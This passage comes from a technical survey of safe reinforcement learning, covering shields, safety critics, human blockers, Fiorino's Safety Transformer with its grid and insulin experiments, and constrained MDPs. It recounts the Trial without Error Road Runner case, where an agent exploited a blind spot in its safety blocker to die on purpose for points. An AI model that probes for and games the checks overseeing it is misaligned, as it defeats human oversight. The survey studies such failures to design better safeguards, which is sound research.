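When the indicator exceeded a threshold, the program stopped exploring at random and steered the agent towards less hazardous cells. Fiorino and colleagues used thresholds of 0.12 and 0.33. By the calculation above, 0.12 keeps the agent out of all eight cells around the failure cell, while 0.33 lets the agent stand right beside it. They report that adjusting the threshold reduced or eliminated failures and that the agent still learned the shortest safe path, but they give no failure counts for the grid.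 They also tried two failure cells, a version that weights each failure by its cost, and a grid where the agent moved up 70% of the time.

The indicator was then applied to a simulated hospital department, where a program guides patients between rooms and a wrong turn can expose them to radiation. The model had 14 states, and the indicator used a one-step lookahead. A threshold of 0.33 prevented every failure during training, whereas 0.5 only made failures less frequent.

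The indicator is easy to interpret, but it comes from known move probabilities, so in these experiments it is closer to a small shield than to a critic. Without a model, a designer would have to estimate it by counting failures. Fiorino and colleagues also warn against looking too many steps ahead. A random walker eventually reaches the failure cell from almost anywhere, so over a long horizon the indicator would mark nearly every cell as hazardous, including cells a competent agent could cross safely.

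### From weighted risk to recovery policies

Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state and learned it with an update like the one above, alongside the usual estimate of reward. Their algorithm chose the action with the highest value of ξ × reward − risk, rather than filtering actions. It started with ξ at zero and raised it until the risk in some state exceeded a limit.

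The test grid was 6 by 6, with error states along two edges and two goals, one of them close to the error states. With a probability of 0.21, the agent moved in one of the three directions it had not chosen. The risk limit was 0.13. The policy with the highest reward had a mean value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two cells. The policy with the lowest risk kept all 25 non-error cells within the limit, and its mean value was 0.442, only about 4% lower. The algorithm found a policy between the two that also stayed within the limit everywhere.

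In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and replace every catastrophic action with a safe one. They then trained a neural network, the "blocker", to imitate these decisions, and it filtered the agent's actions for the rest of training. They set its threshold low to catch as many catastrophes as possible, which also caused some false alarms.

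In Pong the agent had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, the blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker failed after 16 million frames. The agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and it discovered that the blocker did not recognise the danger of waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The agent's death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor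 of 20. A reward-seeking agent effectively searches for the blocker's mistakes, so accuracy on the original recordings is a poor predictor of later safety.

In 2019, Fatemi and colleagues proposed a softer rule in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. The rule caps an action's probability at one minus its estimated risk of leading to a dead end. An action with a risk of 0.8 may have a probability of at most 0.2, and an action that is certain to lead to a dead end is forbidden. The cap is lenient for moderate risks. If the lava counts as a dead end, the agent could take the short route up to 81.5% of the time, and at that rate about 15% of all agents would die.

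Srinivasan and colleagues returned to a hard cutoff. They first train the critic on an easier task where failures are acceptable. The critic then filters actions on the new task, with the least risky action as the fallback. They tested this in three simulations:

- An agent crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits or took a longer way round. It fell in 1% of the time during learning. With ε at 0.05 it went round the pits, and with ε at 0.2 it used the bridge.
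- A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while an unfiltered robot fell about three times as often.
- A robot hand learned to rotate a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often than with any rival method, but an unfiltered agent performed the task better.

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) switches to a second policy when the estimated risk is too high. Before the main task begins, it learns from stored data where violations are likely and how to get away from them. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) describes an earlier, related method in which a robot tries small variations on demonstrated behaviour and falls back on that behaviour whenever it enters an unfamiliar region.

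The safety policy can rescue the agent only if it takes over in time, so Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, use critics that estimate whether a rescue is still possible and how long it would take. They tested the method on a simulated drone and on a cart that balances a pole, both of which fail if the agent acts at random or does nothing. The worst drone run had 7 mistakes in a million steps, and the worst cart run had 27 in half a million. Some runs had none. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary learner, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track.

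In the main cart experiments, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. One pre-trained safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25. The researchers traced the failures to states that pre-training had hardly covered.

### Carrying the estimate to new grids

Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, tested whether an agent can use failures in one grid to stay safe in another. They trained an agent for 4,000 episodes in a 10-by-10 grid with an obstacle that moved up and down. The agent explored at random 60% of the time and often collided. The researchers labelled a state unsafe if the agent collided within the next two steps, then trained a classifier to recognise unsafe states from the directions of the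 agent and the obstacle and the distance between them. These inputs do not depend on the agent's position in the grid, so the classifier could work in grids it was not trained on.

They then randomly generated three 15-by-15 grids, each with a moving obstacle and five blocked cells. Whenever the classifier flagged a state as unsafe, a handwritten policy took over and either moved the agent out of the obstacle's path or made it wait. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs, for two learning algorithms.

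| Algorithm | Grid | Without classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% |
| Q-learning | 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Q-learning | 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| SARSA | 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| SARSA | 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| SARSA | 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents with the classifier also reached the goal more often in all six comparisons. This is good evidence that a simple classifier can transfer between grids when the hazard behaves the same way. But only the handwritten policy had a "do nothing" action, so some of the benefit may come from being able to wait. The classifier labelled 92% of states correctly, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, was only 0.83 with data from Q-learning and 0.77 with data from SARSA.

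Transfer can also make an agent too cautious. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, examined an earlier critic built from solutions to several similar grids. The critic treats an action as unsafe if it scores below the average for its state. Unless all actions in a state score the same, at least one is below average, so the filter rejects an action even in an empty room. In three grids with rivers of lava, the agent using this filter stayed near its starting point and earned no reward.

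Doan and colleagues added a check that compares the current state with stored examples of unsafe states and consults the critic only if it finds a similar one. With this check, the agent explored the whole grid and reached the goal, with far fewer violations than unfiltered agents but more than with the original critic. They ran each method only three times, and the results varied widely in two of the grids. Still, the fault they identified follows from the filtering rule, because a filter that compares actions only with each other can't recognise a state where all of them are safe.

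### Who has to fail first

The main objection to all these methods is that failures must happen before a critic can learn from them. The usual solution is to collect the failures in a simulator. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained their safety policies in simulation for 2 to 2.5 million steps, longer than the exploration those policies then protected. Simulated training works if the simulator fails in the same way as the real system, but Saunders and colleagues argue that nobody can accurately simulate people for many tasks, and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical.

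Human blocking needs no simulator and no actual failures, since the person stops each catastrophe before it happens. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as the time per label, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total was this low because the beginner agent attempted catastrophes so often. A more careful agent might attempt one in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days. The person must also be able to foresee the danger. The experiments used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so they did not test dead ends.

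The remaining reply, that one set of failures can protect many later tasks, is reasonable, but published results often don't count the initial failures. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, a 2023 paper on transferring safe behaviour, a "guide" agent first learns in a controlled environment that permits violations, and the evaluation excludes this phase. The collision rates in Entezami and colleagues' table also exclude the 4,000 pre-training episodes. With Q-learning, the classifier prevented about 840 collisions across the three new grids. If a quarter of the pre-training episodes had ended in a collision, the method would have caused more collisions than it prevented, and it would have needed a fourth or fifth grid to make up the difference.

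The objection therefore doesn't rule out the approach when early failures do little harm or the critic will be reused for many tasks. It is strongest when a real system has a new hazard that nobody can simulate, which is one reason to train on safe behaviour alone.

### How a critic can erase its own warnings

A filter that prevents failures also removes them from the data. If the critic keeps training on those data, it may start to rate dangerous actions as safe.

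Suppose, for example, that a critic scores states, and that agents exploring freely from a cell beside the lava fall in on one visit in four. The critic has learned the correct value of 0.25. This exceeds the cap of 0.1, so the filter now guides every agent safely out of the cell, and the critic records each visit as safe. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, each safe visit multiplies the estimate by 0.9. After nine visits it is 0.097, and the filter stops intervening, although agents exploring freely would still fall in on one visit in four. If the next agent falls in, the estimate rises to 0.187, but six more protected visits bring it below the cap again. The estimate drops below the cap because the critic correctly learns the risk to agents the filter protects, which is lower than the risk without the filter.

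A table of action scores avoids this problem, because the entry for a blocked action doesn't change while the action stays blocked. A neural network has no separate entries, so training it on safe actions can also lower its estimates for dangerous ones. Ju and colleagues warn that as failures become rare, a critic trained mostly on recent safe data can forget earlier failures. Saunders and colleagues observed such forgetting in an agent that received large penalties for catastrophes in Pong. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

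An estimate that starts too low, by contrast, can only be corrected by failures. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, an October 2026 paper, includes a 100-by-120 grid in which a belt of hazardous cells blocks the direct route. Each hazardous cell has a crash probability of 0.012, so the direct route, which crosses twelve of them, has a crash risk of about 13.5%. A safe detour takes 136 steps instead of 91. A risk-averse agent with a single-number estimate of the crash probability drove through the belt when the estimate was based on 67 or fewer observations. With 90 observations it still did so in 73% of runs, and it reliably took the detour only with 167 or more. A crash occurs about once in 83 observations, so a small sample often contains none. If a supervisor prevents the crashes without recording them, the estimate stays too low.

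Ju and colleagues store failures separately and include a fixed share of them in every round of training, however rare new ones become. Human blocking is another remedy, because each blocked action is labelled catastrophic in the blocker's training data even though no catastrophe followed. Srinivasan and colleagues keep the pre-training data informative by favouring actions just below the risk cap, where the critic's mistakes are most likely to show. They then leave the critic unchanged on the new task. This prevents it from forgetting but also from learning about new dangers, and the first Road Runner blocker kept letting the agent die in the same corner until people corrected its data.

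## Learning the safety estimate from safe trajectories alone

Some designers have neither the model that a shield requires nor the examples of failure that a safety critic requires, but they do have records of a system that has run safely. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering* (Fiorino, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the Politecnico di Torino, proposes training the filter only on such records.

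Designers can't easily check that a list of everything that makes a situation unsafe is complete, but sensors and digital services produce large amounts of data about systems in normal operation. The people or programs that produced the data only have to act safely. They don't have to be good at the task, because reinforcement learning will improve performance later.

Learning the safety estimate from safe trajectories alone is attractive where failures are unacceptable and safe operation is routine. It is difficult because these trajectories contain no unsafe examples.

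### What safe records leave open

Suppose a warehouse's records show that no robot crossed a certain corner all year. The corner may have a hole in the floor, or the robots may never have had a reason to go there. The records fit both explanations. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls constraint learning ill-posed because many sets of constraints are consistent with the same demonstrations. To choose one set, a method has to assume something about the demonstrators.

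Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrators are efficient. If a robot takes ten steps when a six-step route exists, the six-step route must be unsafe. Their program generates such lower-cost trajectories, labels them unsafe, and searches for an unsafe region that each of them enters and the demonstrations avoid. The region it learns is guaranteed to lie within the true unsafe region. But to generate these trajectories, the program needs the system's dynamics and the cost of each trajectory, which is much of what a shield needs.

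Other methods look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations, which keeps them from forbidding too much. The one-class tree method draws a boundary around the demonstrated states with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, so a person can read the result.

Fiorino's method instead relies on demonstrators who try to show as many safe moves in as many situations as they can, so a move that never appears is probably unsafe. The designer doesn't need costs or dynamics, but does need unusual demonstrators who explore widely and never make a mistake. Routine hospital records would be a poor fit because doctors tend to treat similar patients similarly. The filter will tend to block any safe cell that the data leave out.

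### How a Transformer turns a history into scores

Fiorino's filter, the Safety Transformer, scores each available action based on the agent's history. A Transformer is a neural network for sequences, introduced in 2017 and now best known from language models. It works on tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and grid cells in Fiorino's first experiment.

The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, because the later computations would otherwise ignore the order.

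The main operation is called attention. From each token's vector, the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, which gives a relevance score for each. The token's new vector is a weighted average of all the values, with higher weights for more relevant tokens:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence, and d is the length of each query and key. Dividing by √d keeps training stable. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. For example, with relevance scores of 2, 0 and 1, the powers are 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The first token's value then gets about two thirds of the weight in the token's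 new vector. This lets any part of the history affect the result, however long ago it happened.

Each layer of the network runs several attention computations in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The grid version has four layers with eight computations each. A small network at the end produces one raw score per action, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. If four of five actions have a raw score of 0 and the fifth has −3.3, the four get 0.248 each and the fifth gets 0.009. Safe actions have to share a total probability of one, which is why Fiorino's thresholds are as low as 0.15 and 0.05.

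Training reduces the difference between the network's output and a "target safety distribution". Fiorino does not explain where the targets come from, which is not obvious because each step of a recorded trajectory shows only one action. The simplest possibility is that the target is the action the demonstrator took next. The network would then be learning to imitate, by estimating how often demonstrators took each action after similar histories. Those frequencies indicate safety only to the extent that demonstrators took all the safe actions equally often.

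### Why the history can matter

In an MDP, the current state contains everything that affects what happens next, but the agent often observes only part of it. For example, a glucose reading doesn't show how much of the insulin from an hour ago has yet to act. Some safety rules also refer directly to the past. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) trains a model on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe and passes the model's summary of the history to the policy, which could not fully comply with the constraint if it received only the current state.

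Whole safe trajectories also exclude actions that would cause harm later, as long as the harm would occur before the recording ends. For example, if an insulin dose would push glucose too low an hour later, it can't appear in a trajectory that continues past that point and stays in range throughout. The same is true of a step into a dead end. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a horizon or calculate anything over it.

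### The five steps

During reinforcement learning, the Safety Transformer no longer changes. It supplies the scores in the filter loop from the first section:

1. The Safety Transformer receives the history, which is the sequence of states from the start of the episode to the present.
2. It outputs a probability distribution over the actions available in the current state.
3. An action selector removes every action whose probability does not exceed the threshold.
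4. The learning agent chooses one of the remaining actions.
5. The program adds the resulting state to the history.

The Safety Transformer never receives the reward, and it leaves the choice of action to the agent, whereas a Decision Transformer selects the actions itself. Because the history must consist of tokens, the designer must divide any continuous states into a finite number of values.

If no action passes, the program ends the episode. Fiorino reports that this never happened and suggests that the environments may be part of the reason, but the thresholds are low enough to explain it. The probabilities add up to one, so with five actions at least one must be 0.2 or more, above the threshold of 0.15. With 15 actions, at least one must be about 0.067 or more, above the threshold of 0.05.

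Shen's (2024) master's thesis at Waseda University, *Pre-controller for Safe Reinforcement Learning using Transformer with State-Action-Reward Representations*, describes a filter that looks similar. It uses a Transformer to assess actions in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. But Shen derived the safety signal from failures, by calculating how strongly each moment in half a million recorded steps of an earlier agent's play was associated with an unsuccessful ending. Scaling the reward by this number reduced the "collision frequency" from 0.4 to 0.1, while adding the number as an extra input reduced the frequency only to 0.3. These differences are uncertain because each model was evaluated on only ten games. Shen also did not train a separate agent behind the filter, so the thesis is closer to the work on safety critics and offers little evidence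 about learning from safe data alone.

### A grid with a moving trap

Fiorino's first experiment uses a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner in as few steps as possible. Two cells are permanent traps. A third trap moves down the middle column, spending three steps in each of the top three rows before returning to the top. The agent can move in four directions or pause. Nothing is random. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters a trap or has taken 24 steps.

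The history contains only the cells the agent has occupied, so the Safety Transformer has to infer the moving trap's position from the number of steps so far.

The filter's training data consist of 325 different safe 25-step trajectories from expert demonstrations. Only four end at the goal, none by an optimal route. Fiorino tested the trained filter in two ways.

The first was a stress test with no learning agent. At each step, the program picked uniformly at random among the actions that scored above 0.15. It never entered a trap in 50,000 trajectories totaling 798,051 steps. The trajectories are described as having uniformly random lengths between 3 and 24 steps, which would give an average of 13.5 steps instead of the reported 15.96. The description can't be quite right, but this hardly affects the result.

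In the second test, an agent learned the task while the filter screened its actions. It used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The agent trained for 2,000 episodes, or 35,215 steps, without entering a trap, and found an optimal route of 8 steps. The goal is four rows down and four columns across, so 8 steps would be the minimum even without traps.

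Fiorino also ran REINFORCE on the 325 recorded trajectories alone, and the resulting policy needed 17 steps. For some cells, the recordings contain no action at certain time steps. The optimal route requires moving east from the third row and fourth column at step 5. If the demonstrators only ever paused there at that step, an agent restricted to the recordings can't learn to do anything else.

The filtered agent found the 8-step route, so the filter probably allowed moves that the data did not contain at those exact times. This is the best sign in the experiment that the Safety Transformer generalised. But the comparison with 17 steps may exaggerate the gap, because REINFORCE is an on-policy algorithm, designed to learn from its own choices. A method designed for recorded data might have found a shorter route in the same trajectories.

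### One decision in detail

Fiorino gives a history in which going north would be fatal. The table shows this history alongside the position of the moving trap. Each pair is a row and a column, and all numbering starts at 0.

| Step | Agent | Moving trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 3–4 | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 5 | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 6–7 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 8 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
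| 9 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 10 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |

The agent now chooses its move for step 11. The trap stays at (0, 2) for that step, directly north of the agent. The Safety Transformer gives north a score of 0.009, south 0.247, and east, west and pause 0.248 each. With the threshold at 0.15, the selector removes north and keeps the rest.

Fiorino puts the collision at step 12, which is right only if the count starts at 1. This matters because the trap moves at step 12. Suppose the agent pauses at step 11 and then has to choose again. The trap is about to enter (1, 2), so pausing would now be fatal, while the cell to the north becomes free. The safe action and the fatal one have switched, although the agent hasn't moved. A filter that takes only the current cell as input must get one of the two decisions wrong.

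In another example, the agent is at (2, 3) after step 14. The trap is at (1, 2) and will move to (2, 2), the cell west of the agent, on the next step. West scores 0.010, although that cell is still empty when the agent chooses. South, which leads to a permanent trap, scores 0.009, and the three safe actions score about 0.33 each. In both examples, the scores match where the trap will be.

### How much the grid result proves

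Fiorino emphasises that the network trained on only 325 trajectories, a tiny fraction of the possible safe ones. With about four safe actions at each step, 24 moves allow roughly 4^24, or 280 trillion, safe trajectories.

This comparison makes the generalisation look far more impressive than it is. Whether a move is safe depends only on the agent's cell and on where the trap is in its nine-step cycle. That makes 25 × 9 = 225 combinations, some of which the agent can't survive. The 325 trajectories contain about 8,000 visits to cells, an average of about 36 for each combination. Nearly all the stress-test trajectories must have been new as sequences, but they consisted largely of combinations that the data covered.

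The grid also has no dead ends. An agent outside the moving trap's three cells can always pause, and one inside them can always step sideways. Avoiding the trap never requires looking more than one move ahead, so the experiment doesn't test whether whole trajectories help the filter detect danger further ahead.

A lookup table would be much simpler than the Transformer and might have worked as well. It would have 1,125 entries, one for each combination of cell, phase of the cycle and action. A program could fill it by counting moves in the recordings, and a researcher could check every entry against the rules of the grid. The Transformer's advantage is that nobody had to specify the cycle in advance. But its scores depend on the whole history, so two agents in the same cell at the same step may receive different scores, and nobody could check every possible history.

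Sampling is the practical alternative, but a sample without failures does not rule them out. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 50,000 trajectories without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6 in 100,000.

That limit applies only to an agent that picks among the permitted actions at random. It wanders and seldom crosses the grid within 24 steps, so it tests the cells near the goal less than those near the start. A learning agent seeks reward, which in the Road Runner experiment from the previous section led it straight to the blocker's blind spot. The training run therefore adds useful evidence, but less than one might expect from 35,215 steps. The grid is deterministic, so an agent that has settled on a route repeats the same history and receives the same scores every time.

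Fiorino gives no results for an agent without the filter. The dissertation states that such an agent would certainly have entered traps repeatedly, perhaps thousands of times. It plausibly would have entered them often, but without those results we can't tell how many entries the filter prevented, or whether it made learning faster or slower.

Sequence length is another limit. The Safety Transformer was trained on sequences of at most 25 steps, and Fiorino warns that its output would be invalid for longer ones. A designer could cut off the oldest part of a long history, but in this grid the history would then no longer show how many steps had passed, which is the filter's main clue to the trap's position.

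### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Fiorino's second experiment is harder because it involves randomness. A person with type 1 diabetes produces little or no insulin and needs it from injections or a pump. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose too high, and too much makes it dangerously low. The experiment uses a version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for testing insulin treatments. This version, from Xie (2018), *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, includes 30 virtual patients. Fiorino chose one of them, an adolescent, as the most unstable.

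The agent receives a glucose reading every three minutes and sets the pump to one of 15 rates between 0 and 0.070 units per minute. Readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL count as safe. The reward is highest between 90 and 150, and the penalty is heavier for low glucose than for high. An episode lasts about 18 hours. Fiorino doesn't expect the filter to prevent every unsafe reading, since the simulator's randomness makes some unavoidable.

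The Safety Transformer for this task has six layers, and its history includes doses as well as readings. It trained on 900 trajectories that all stay in the safe range for the full 18 hours. The learning agent used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. For comparison, Fiorino trained another PPO agent without the filter.

| Run | Steps | Unsafe steps | Share |
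|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted doses | 3,610,000 | 28,501 | 0.79% |
| PPO training with the filter | 1,083,000 | 10,152 | 0.94% |
| PPO training without the filter | 1,083,000 | 245,859 | 22.7% |

The filter cut the number of unsafe steps by 96%. In every 18 hours of simulated time, the time spent outside the safe range fell from about four hours to about ten minutes. This is the strongest result in the dissertation because both agents used the same algorithm for the same number of steps.

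The first two rows are also relevant to the value of stress tests. With the same filter, the learning agent spent slightly more time in unsafe states than the random agent. The difference might be due to chance, but it suggests that random sampling doesn't give an upper limit on the risk for an agent with goals of its own.

After training, Fiorino ran the agent 100 times without the filter. Its readings were in the safe range 99.5% of the time and in the narrower target range 84.9% of the time. For a PPO agent trained only on the 900 recorded trajectories, the figures for the same two ranges were 88.3% and 42.9%, so training through direct experience worked much better than training on the recordings alone.

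Fiorino concludes that filtering did not harm performance. That may be true, but supporting it requires a comparison with the agent trained without the filter, and the dissertation doesn't give that agent's final score.

### One patient and two small meals

The simulated day includes two meals, with printed sizes of 0.2 and 0.5. In Xie's examples, which also list a time and a size for each meal, sizes range from 10 to 80. If Fiorino passed the printed numbers to the simulator unchanged, the patient ate almost nothing, and the experiment left out one of the main things that disturb blood glucose. The task would still not have been trivial, because in Fiorino's trial runs the highest constant dose lowered glucose so far that the simulation stopped early, and giving no insulin also took the patient out of the safe range. But finding a suitable dose between these extremes is easier when meals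 don't disturb glucose.

In each of the 900 training trajectories, the patient stays in range for 18 hours, but Fiorino doesn't explain how this was achieved. If a controller can already do this reliably, the filter lets an agent improve on safe but mediocre treatment, which is a real benefit but a narrower one than safe learning from scratch. If the program instead generated many trajectories and discarded the unsafe ones, failures occurred during data collection, and a real patient would have suffered them.

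Perfectly safe records may also be hard to find under more realistic conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight algorithms designed for safety in a related simulator. Even on the patients used for training, seven kept glucose in range only 83% to 89% of the time, and the eighth kept it in range only 37% of the time.

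The main finding is that the seven better algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range when treating new patients. Each policy trained on one patient from its group and then treated nine others without further training. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb it, and the agent observes neither directly.

Kwon and colleagues measured this loss in policies, but a filter trained on one patient has the same problem. A dose that kept Fiorino's adolescent in range could be an overdose for someone more sensitive to insulin, and the Safety Transformer would have no data from which to learn this. Choosing an unstable patient makes the test harder, but the data still come from only one patient.

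A filter that uses the history could adapt to each patient, since the response to earlier doses shows how sensitive the patient is. Kwon and colleagues' filter does this by estimating from recent data how the current patient responds. It then predicts glucose up to two hours ahead for several candidate doses and makes the policy less likely to choose those with a dangerous forecast. For type 1 diabetes, it raised the time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the eight algorithms and made almost no difference for the other two. A Safety Transformer might learn to adapt in a similar way from safe records of many patients, but Fiorino's experiment could not show this because it used only one patient.

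### The limitations Fiorino names

Fiorino's dissertation lists dependence on the data as its first limitation. Poor coverage or hidden biases in the data can make the filter too cautious or let unsafe actions through. Fiorino also warns that Transformers sometimes produce confident errors, known as hallucinations. None appeared in the experiments, but rating an unsafe action as safe even once may cause serious harm. Such an error is hard to foresee because researchers only partly understand how these networks produce their output.

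Computation is another concern, because the amount attention requires grows with the square of the history's length. At one reading every three minutes, a week contains about nine times as many steps as one of Fiorino's episodes, so attention over the whole week would take almost 90 times as much computation.

Both environments are also fairly simple, and Fiorino considers tests with many more states and actions a crucial next step. The method has no formal guarantee. Its thresholds are based partly on theory and partly on judgement, and bounding the probability that a filtered agent enters an unsafe state remains future work.

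## Building safety into the policy instead of filtering its actions

Shields, safety critics and the Safety Transformer all rest on the assumption that the learning agent will propose harmful actions and that a separate component has to stop them. Many researchers would rather train the policy itself to keep harm within a set limit. They think a policy that has learned to do this doesn't need a separate component to filter its actions.

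The case for building safety into the policy is reasonable. A filter doesn't favour the safer actions among those it permits, whereas penalising a policy for harm encourages it to choose them. A budget also suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as wear on a valve, when banning every instance would make the task impossible. Filters can be expensive too. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many learning algorithms need so many trials that guarding all of them with engineered corrections or human supervisors could cost too much.

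### Safety as a budget

The standard model for this approach is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost function and a budget B to an ordinary MDP. At each step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. If R is the total reward of an episode and C is its total cost, the problem is:

maximize the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ B

Suppose falling into lava costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. The average cost per episode is then the probability of falling in, so a budget of 0.1 allows an average of one fall in ten episodes. Where costs can add up within an episode, a policy can meet its budget despite a rare episode with a very high cost. If 99 episodes cost nothing and the hundredth costs 1,000, the average is 10, which meets a budget of 10.

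The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constraint with a price on cost. The price λ is known as the multiplier, and the policy learns to maximize

L = average R − λ × (average C − B)

Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted sum of reward and risk had a similar form. Here the multiplier adjusts itself to the measured cost, at a rate set by the step size η:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − B))

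At the lava fork, the short route has a risk of 0.185 and the long route has none. Suppose the short route earns 6 on average, counting the agents that die, and the long route earns 4. The budget is 0.1, η is 20 and λ starts at zero, so the policy first learns to take the short route. After one batch of episodes, the update is

new λ = 0 + 20 × (0.185 − 0.1) = 1.7

The short route is now worth 6 − 1.7 × 0.185, or about 5.7, which is still more than 4. The policy switches to the long route only when λ exceeds about 10.8, which takes seven updates. With 100 episodes per batch, about 130 agents die before then. No agents die on the long route, so λ falls by 2 and the policy returns to the short route. It keeps alternating and takes the short route about 54% of the time, which uses up the budget exactly.

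These deaths are expected with this method, because the multiplier rises only after the agent has incurred too much cost. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) write in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this kind usually don't guarantee safety during learning, and that the agent may take many unsafe actions before they converge. Starting λ at 11 would have avoided the early deaths in the example, but the designer would have needed to know the risks and rewards of both routes to choose that number.

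### Predicting actions from recordings

In offline learning, an agent learns only from recorded data, so it can't cause harm during training because it never acts. This makes the Lagrangian method harder to use, since the program can't run a new policy to measure its cost and has to estimate the cost from episodes that other policies produced. Liu and colleagues explain why errors matter more in estimates of cost than in estimates of reward. If a program overestimates the reward of every policy by the same amount, the best policy still ranks first. Cost, however, has to be compared with a fixed budget. If the budget is 10 and a policy's true cost is 12 but its estimated cost is 9, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

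Sequence models such as the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, treat control as prediction and don't use a multiplier. The Decision Transformer represents each step of a recording as three tokens: the return (the total reward from that step to the end), the state, and the action. During training, the network learns to predict each recorded action from the tokens before it. After training, a user specifies a desired return, and the network produces the kind of action that led to such a return in the recordings. The program subtracts each reward from the desired return as it arrives, so the return token always gives the amount still needed.

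None of these tokens concerns safety. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu and colleagues proposed, adds a fourth token for the cost still allowed. For example, suppose an agent starts at (0, 0), the goal is at (0, 3), and there is shallow water at (0, 2). Each step earns −1, the goal earns +10, and entering the water costs 1. A user asks for a return of 7 and allows a cost of 1. After two moves to the right, the network receives this sequence:

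7, 1, (0, 0), right, 8, 1, (0, 1), right, 9, 0, (0, 2)

The return still needed has risen from 7 to 9 because each step earned −1. The cost still allowed has dropped to 0 because the agent is in the water. The network should now predict "right", which reaches the goal and earns the remaining 9 at no further cost.

### When the requested return and cost never occur together

The agent could also avoid the water by stepping down a row, moving three cells to the right and stepping back up. This takes five steps and earns 5. Suppose the user asks for a return of 7 at a cost of 0. The recordings contain a return of 7 with a cost of 1, and a return of 5 with a cost of 0, but never 7 with 0. The network must miss one of the two targets, and its training does not determine which.

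Liu and colleagues settle this by adding relabelled recordings to the data. Their program picks a cost limit at random, then a return higher than any recording achieved at that cost. It copies the recording with the highest return within the limit and shifts the copy's labels to match the chosen limit and return. In the example, it would copy the dry detour and add 2 to every return label, so that the copy begins with 7 and 0. This teaches the network to accept a lower return rather than exceed the cost limit. In their tests without the relabelled copies, the actual cost rose with the requested return until it passed the limit. With the copies, the cost stayed within the limit even when the requested return was very high.

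They tested CDT on five simulated robot tasks, such as running fast between two boundaries, with a limit of ten violations per episode. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with reward scaled so that 100 matches the best recording and 0 the worst.

| Policy | Reward | Cost divided by limit |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| CDT without relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| CDT with one fixed action per situation | 86.0 | 4.55 |
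| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 |
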